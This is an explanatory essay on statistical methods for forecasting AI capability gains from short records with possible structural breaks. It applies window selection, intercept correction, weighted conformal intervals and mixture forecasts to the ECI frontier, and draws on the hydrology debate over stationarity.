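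The forecaster also has to estimate σ² from the same few gains. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show that this multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor is 1.15 for 16 gains and 3 for four. For three gains this expectation is infinite, but a forecaster can still calculate an interval from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

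Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and solar modules, though most were chemicals. For each past year they estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, then forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 hindcasts.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between successive shocks. A forecaster could allow for it by making intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

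They also varied the number of past changes from four to 16. Errors kept falling as the number rose, roughly as they would if the drift never changed. Some of the records clearly contained breaks, but using more history still helped on average.

This is good evidence for keeping old years, with two reservations. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to leave out. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier records, so AI gains may vary more than the costs of most chemicals do.

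### When to drop old years

Dropping the years before a break removes their bias but leaves fewer years to average. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) analyses this trade-off and shows that data from before a break can still improve a forecast.

In the simplest case, the record has n₁ old years and n₂ new ones, the average gain shifted by δ at the break, and the noise has variance σ² throughout. Next year's shock adds σ² to the expected squared error whichever years the forecaster uses, so only the error in the estimated average matters. Using the new years alone, the expected squared error in that average is σ²/n₂. Pooling all the years reduces the variance to σ²/(n₁ + n₂) but biases the average by n₁δ/(n₁ + n₂). Pooling is therefore better if

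[n₁/(n₁ + n₂)]²δ² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂) < σ²/n₂,

which simplifies to

δ² < σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Suppose the average gain rises from 12 to 14 points after four years, the noise has a standard deviation of 4, and the forecaster has seen one year at the new pace. The squared shift is 4, below the threshold of 20, so the forecaster should keep the old years even though the pace has changed. The expected squared error in the estimated average is 5.8 with the old years included and 16 without them.

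The right-hand side of the rule is also the variance of the estimated shift, so a break is worth correcting for only if the true shift is larger than the standard error of its estimate. Ordinary tests check for any shift at all, which is a weaker condition.

*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) presents a test of whether dropping the data from before a break would improve a forecast. For a break at a known date in a long record, the squared ratio of the shift to its standard error must exceed 7.00 at the 5% level, compared with 3.84 in the usual test for a break. In 130 monthly economic and financial series, a standard test found breaks in 21.9% of the samples under one forecasting model and 11.4% under another. The stricter test found them in 10.2% and 3.7%, respectively.

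The ECI frontier gained 7.6 points in 2023, 16.5 in 2024, 12.4 in 2025 and 18.9 in 2026 up to November. If the pace changed at the start of 2024, the average yearly gain rose by 8.3 points. The scatter of the last three gains gives that shift a standard error of 3.8, so the squared ratio of the shift to its standard error is 4.8. In a long record, 4.8 would pass the ordinary threshold but not Boot and Pick's. With only three gains to estimate the noise, even the ordinary threshold rises to 18.5. The case for dropping 2023 therefore depends on the known change in training methods.

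Pesaran and Timmermann's rule assumes that no further break occurs in the forecast period. It also requires the date and size of the last break, which are hard to estimate. In simulations with 100 to 200 observations, Pesaran and Timmermann found that estimating the trade-off usually gave slightly worse forecasts than using only the data after the estimated break.

Averaging over several windows avoids choosing a break date. For the ECI, the mean gain is 15.7 over the last two years, 15.9 over three and 13.9 over four, and the average of these means is 15.1. In the simulations, such averaging did well when breaks were small, but estimating the break date and dropping the earlier data worked better when they were large.

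### Giving old years less weight

A forecaster can also give each older year less weight. If each year counts twice as much as the one before it, the four ECI gains have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and their weighted average is 16.1.

An average that gives each year twice the weight of the year before adapts quickly. If yearly gains shift permanently from 6 points to 14 after a long record at 6, the weighted average reaches 10 after one year at the new pace, 12 after two and 13 after three.

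Weighting recent years more heavily keeps the effective sample small. The variance of a weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of their sum. For the four ECI gains this is 85σ²/225, as if the forecaster had only 2.6 equally weighted years. Even an endless record would be equivalent to only three. If the process is stable, the forecaster keeps reacting to noise and benefits little from a longer record.

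### Correcting for the latest error

Intercept correction keeps the old model and adds the model's most recent error to the new forecast. Economic forecasters have long made such adjustments, and Clements and Hendry (1996) worked out when they help in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*. If the model's constant term has shifted once, before the forecast begins, and nothing else has changed, adding the latest error to the forecast for every later period removes the bias.

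The latest error also contains that year's random shock. The error of a corrected forecast one year ahead is next year's shock minus this year's, which has variance 2σ² instead of σ². Correcting by the average of the last k errors reduces this to σ²(1 + 1/k), but if the break happened less than k years ago, the average includes errors from before the break.

Clements and Hendry tested the correction on UK wages, prices and unemployment, using a model estimated on data up to 1979. The relationship between the three seems to have changed in the 1980s, after a recession and a change in government policy. The table shows errors in forecasts of earnings eight quarters ahead, with the last column calculated from the other two.

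| Correction | Average error | Standard deviation | Overall (root mean square) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Latest error | 2.5% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Average of last four errors | 3.0% | 4.9% | 5.7% |

Adding only the latest error removed most of the bias but made the forecasts slightly worse overall. Adding the average of four errors removed nearly as much bias without adding much noise.

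In mid-November 2026 the ECI frontier was 6 points above Epoch AI's trend line. Extending the line to the end of 2027 gives about 184, and adding the 6-point error raises the forecast to about 190. The correction is right if the frontier has moved to a permanently higher line. If half of the 6 points came from luck with one strong model, the corrected forecast is 3 points too high. A forecaster who is unsure could shrink the correction over time, as Clements and Hendry did in one version of their correction.

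When a forecast is simply an average of past gains, intercept correction just replaces it with the latest gain. The three gains before 2026 average 12.2 points, and the 2026 gain was 6.7 points higher. Adding that error to the average gives 18.9 points, which is the 2026 gain.

### Similar years and separate causes

Nearest-neighbour methods weight past years by their similarity to the present rather than by their age. One common scheme ranks the years from most to least similar and gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the most recent ECI years are also the most similar, this gives a forecast of 15.6 points. The method fails if the features used to measure similarity do not determine the gain, or if the record is too short to contain a close match.

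When no single past year matches the present, several years can be combined into a constructed analog that does. Suppose research spending grew by 2 units in a year with a gain of 8 points and by 4 units in a year with a gain of 14, and is about to grow by 5. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 on the two years reproduce the 5 and give a forecast of −4 + 21 = 17 points. This assumes that the relationship between spending growth and gains stays linear beyond the range of growth in the record. The negative weight also amplifies noise. If the noise in each year's gain is independent with variance σ², the combination has a variance of 2.5σ², compared with 0.5σ² for a plain average of the two years.

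Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong proposed a method called structured analogies, which uses cases from outside the record. Experts list past situations that resemble the present one, rate how similar each is, and match each past outcome to a possible outcome of the present case. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers by a rule fixed in advance. For AI, experts might list earlier changes of method, such as the spread of deep learning around 2010, and note whether faster progress lasted. These cases could supply some of the breaks that a short record lacks. But experts may more easily remember advances that transformed a field than ones that faded after a year, which would make lasting breaks seem more common than they are.

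Forecasting the causes of progress separately can help when one of them is about to change. Suppose progress is 14 points a year, with 6 from growth in compute and 8 from better methods. If compute will grow half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the forecast falls to 11 points a year, while an average of past years stays at 14.

Forecasting from causes works only if the forecaster can predict those causes and if their effects stay the same. Training compute, for example, became a worse guide to capability once OpenAI shifted its effort towards post-training for GPT-5.

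Evidence from other technologies suggests that the benefit of correcting a forecast may be small. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on accumulated production, which should lower costs as producers gain experience. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

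### Intervals with weighted errors

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a forecasting method's past errors, without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. As with yearly gains, if the errors are exchangeable, the next one has a 1/5 chance of being larger in size than all four before it. The forecast plus or minus the largest of those four errors is therefore an 80% interval.

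*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to data whose distribution drifts. The forecaster gives recent errors more weight, choosing the weights without looking at the data. Barber and colleagues prove that the interval keeps its coverage guarantee if the errors are exchangeable, and loses less coverage than the ordinary method if they have drifted.

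Very short records limit the coverage that can be guaranteed. In the calculation, the unknown next error has a weight of 1, the highest allowed. If the weights of the past errors add up to W, a finite interval can guarantee coverage of at most W/(W + 1). Four equal weights of 1 give 80%. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give 65%, and adding more years with the weights still halving could never raise this above 67%. Guaranteeing 90% would require a long record in which each year has at least 89% of the weight of the year after it.

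*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) adds that actual coverage can vary widely when the weights make the effective sample small. The method also works better for gradual drift than for a sudden break, because no weighting of past errors can show how large the errors will be under a process that has not yet begun.

### A forecast for 2027

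The ECI gains show how much these choices matter in practice. The table starts from the November 2026 level of 174.

| Weights | Forecast gain in 2027 | Frontier at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All four years equal | 13.9 | 187.9 |
| Last three years equal | 15.9 | 189.9 |
| Doubling each year | 16.1 | 190.1 |

The forecasts differ by only 2.2 points, much less than the uncertainty in any of them. Under the random-walk model, the 80% interval for the gain is 4.8 to 22.9 points with all four years and 8.8 to 23.1 with the last three. The three-year interval is narrower only because 2023, the most unusual year, no longer contributes to the estimated noise. If shocks are correlated as in Farmer and Lafond's data, it should be about 1.4 times as wide, or 5.8 to 26.1.

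The last gain, 18.9 points, also covers only part of 2026. If the frontier kept rising at its average pace so far in 2026, the full-year gain would be about 22 points, and the three-year average would rise to 17.0. But new records arrive in jumps, so the gain could just as well stay at 18.9.

None of these intervals allows for a new break in 2027. A mixture forecast does, by assigning a probability to a break. In this example, the pace either continues at the three-year average of 15.9 points or breaks in 2027. A break is equally likely to halve the pace to 8.0 or double it to 31.9, and the scatter around each value is the same as in the forecast without a break.

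| Chance of a break in 2027 | 80% interval for the gain | Frontier at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 to 23.1 | 182.8 to 197.1 |
| 10% | 7.8 to 25.8 | 181.8 to 199.8 |
| 25% | 6.7 to 30.7 | 180.7 to 204.7 |

A 25% chance of a break widens the interval by about two-thirds but raises the average forecast by only 1 point. Most of the extra width is at the top, because doubling the pace adds more points than halving it removes.

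The chance of a break is the weakest part of this forecast. One break in four years would suggest a rate of 25% a year, but a single event is consistent with many other rates. The size of a future break is at least as uncertain. The assumed rate matters even more over longer periods, since a 25% chance each year implies a 68% chance of at least one break in four years.

*A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* tests several methods that model breaks explicitly and differ partly in the probability they assign to a future break. Breaks mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of the series, but no method was consistently best.

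### Is stationarity dead?

Hydrologists have argued for years about whether to build change into a forecast. In *Stationarity is dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues defined stationarity as the idea that natural systems vary within an unchanging range. Engineers throughout the developed world had designed water systems on that assumption, but Milly and colleagues argued that human-caused climate change had made it untenable.

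River records did not clearly confirm this. Gabriele Villarini and colleagues ran an elaborate set of tests on peak flows in 50 US rivers and, according to Inkstain's *If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?* (2009), found no clear evidence that stationarity had ended.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards*, replied that stationarity is "immortal". They argued that every hydrological model is uncertain and so needs a stationary random component, and that including change over time in a model unnecessarily may make its predictions worse.

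In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) argue that a model of change is justified only if the forecaster can derive the change by reasoning, as a definite function of time, and then check it against data not used to build the model. Otherwise, the forecaster should use a stationary model with wider uncertainty. The paper gives the example of an artificial series produced by a stationary process with long-lasting swings. Its first 150 values contain a large upward step and a smaller downward one, and most analysts would fit three regimes to them. Treating such swings as known changes makes the future look more predictable than it is.

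Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's rule allows corrections for changes that people understand. If a river now has a dam, they would adjust the older flow data to show how the river would have flowed with the dam in place, then forecast with a stationary model.

In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) agreed with critics that long-lasting natural swings make it extremely hard to reject stationarity from observations alone, and they did not claim to have found a replacement for stationarity. But they argued that physics gives strong reasons to expect a growing change in the water cycle, so waiting for a statistically significant result risks missing a real trend until it is too late to plan for it. They also pointed out that widening the uncertainty for future years is itself a departure from stationarity, because it means the distribution has changed.

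The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give knowledge from outside the record. Some changes in AI records resemble the dam. A new rule on reporting incidents, for example, has a known date, and forecasters can use overlapping data to adjust the earlier counts.

AI's growing role in AI research is more like climate change, because it could plausibly change the trend but there is too little data to measure its effect. It is also much less well understood than the physics of a warming atmosphere, and no tested equation converts AI assistance into ECI points. A forecast that assumes a particular acceleration for 2027 would therefore fail Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's test. But ignoring the possibility of acceleration until the record proves it would be the mistake Milly and colleagues warn about.

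A mixture avoids both problems because it allows for a break without specifying its timing or direction. It can be stationary by Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's definition, but only if the chance of a break is the same every year and the new pace after each break comes from the same distribution.
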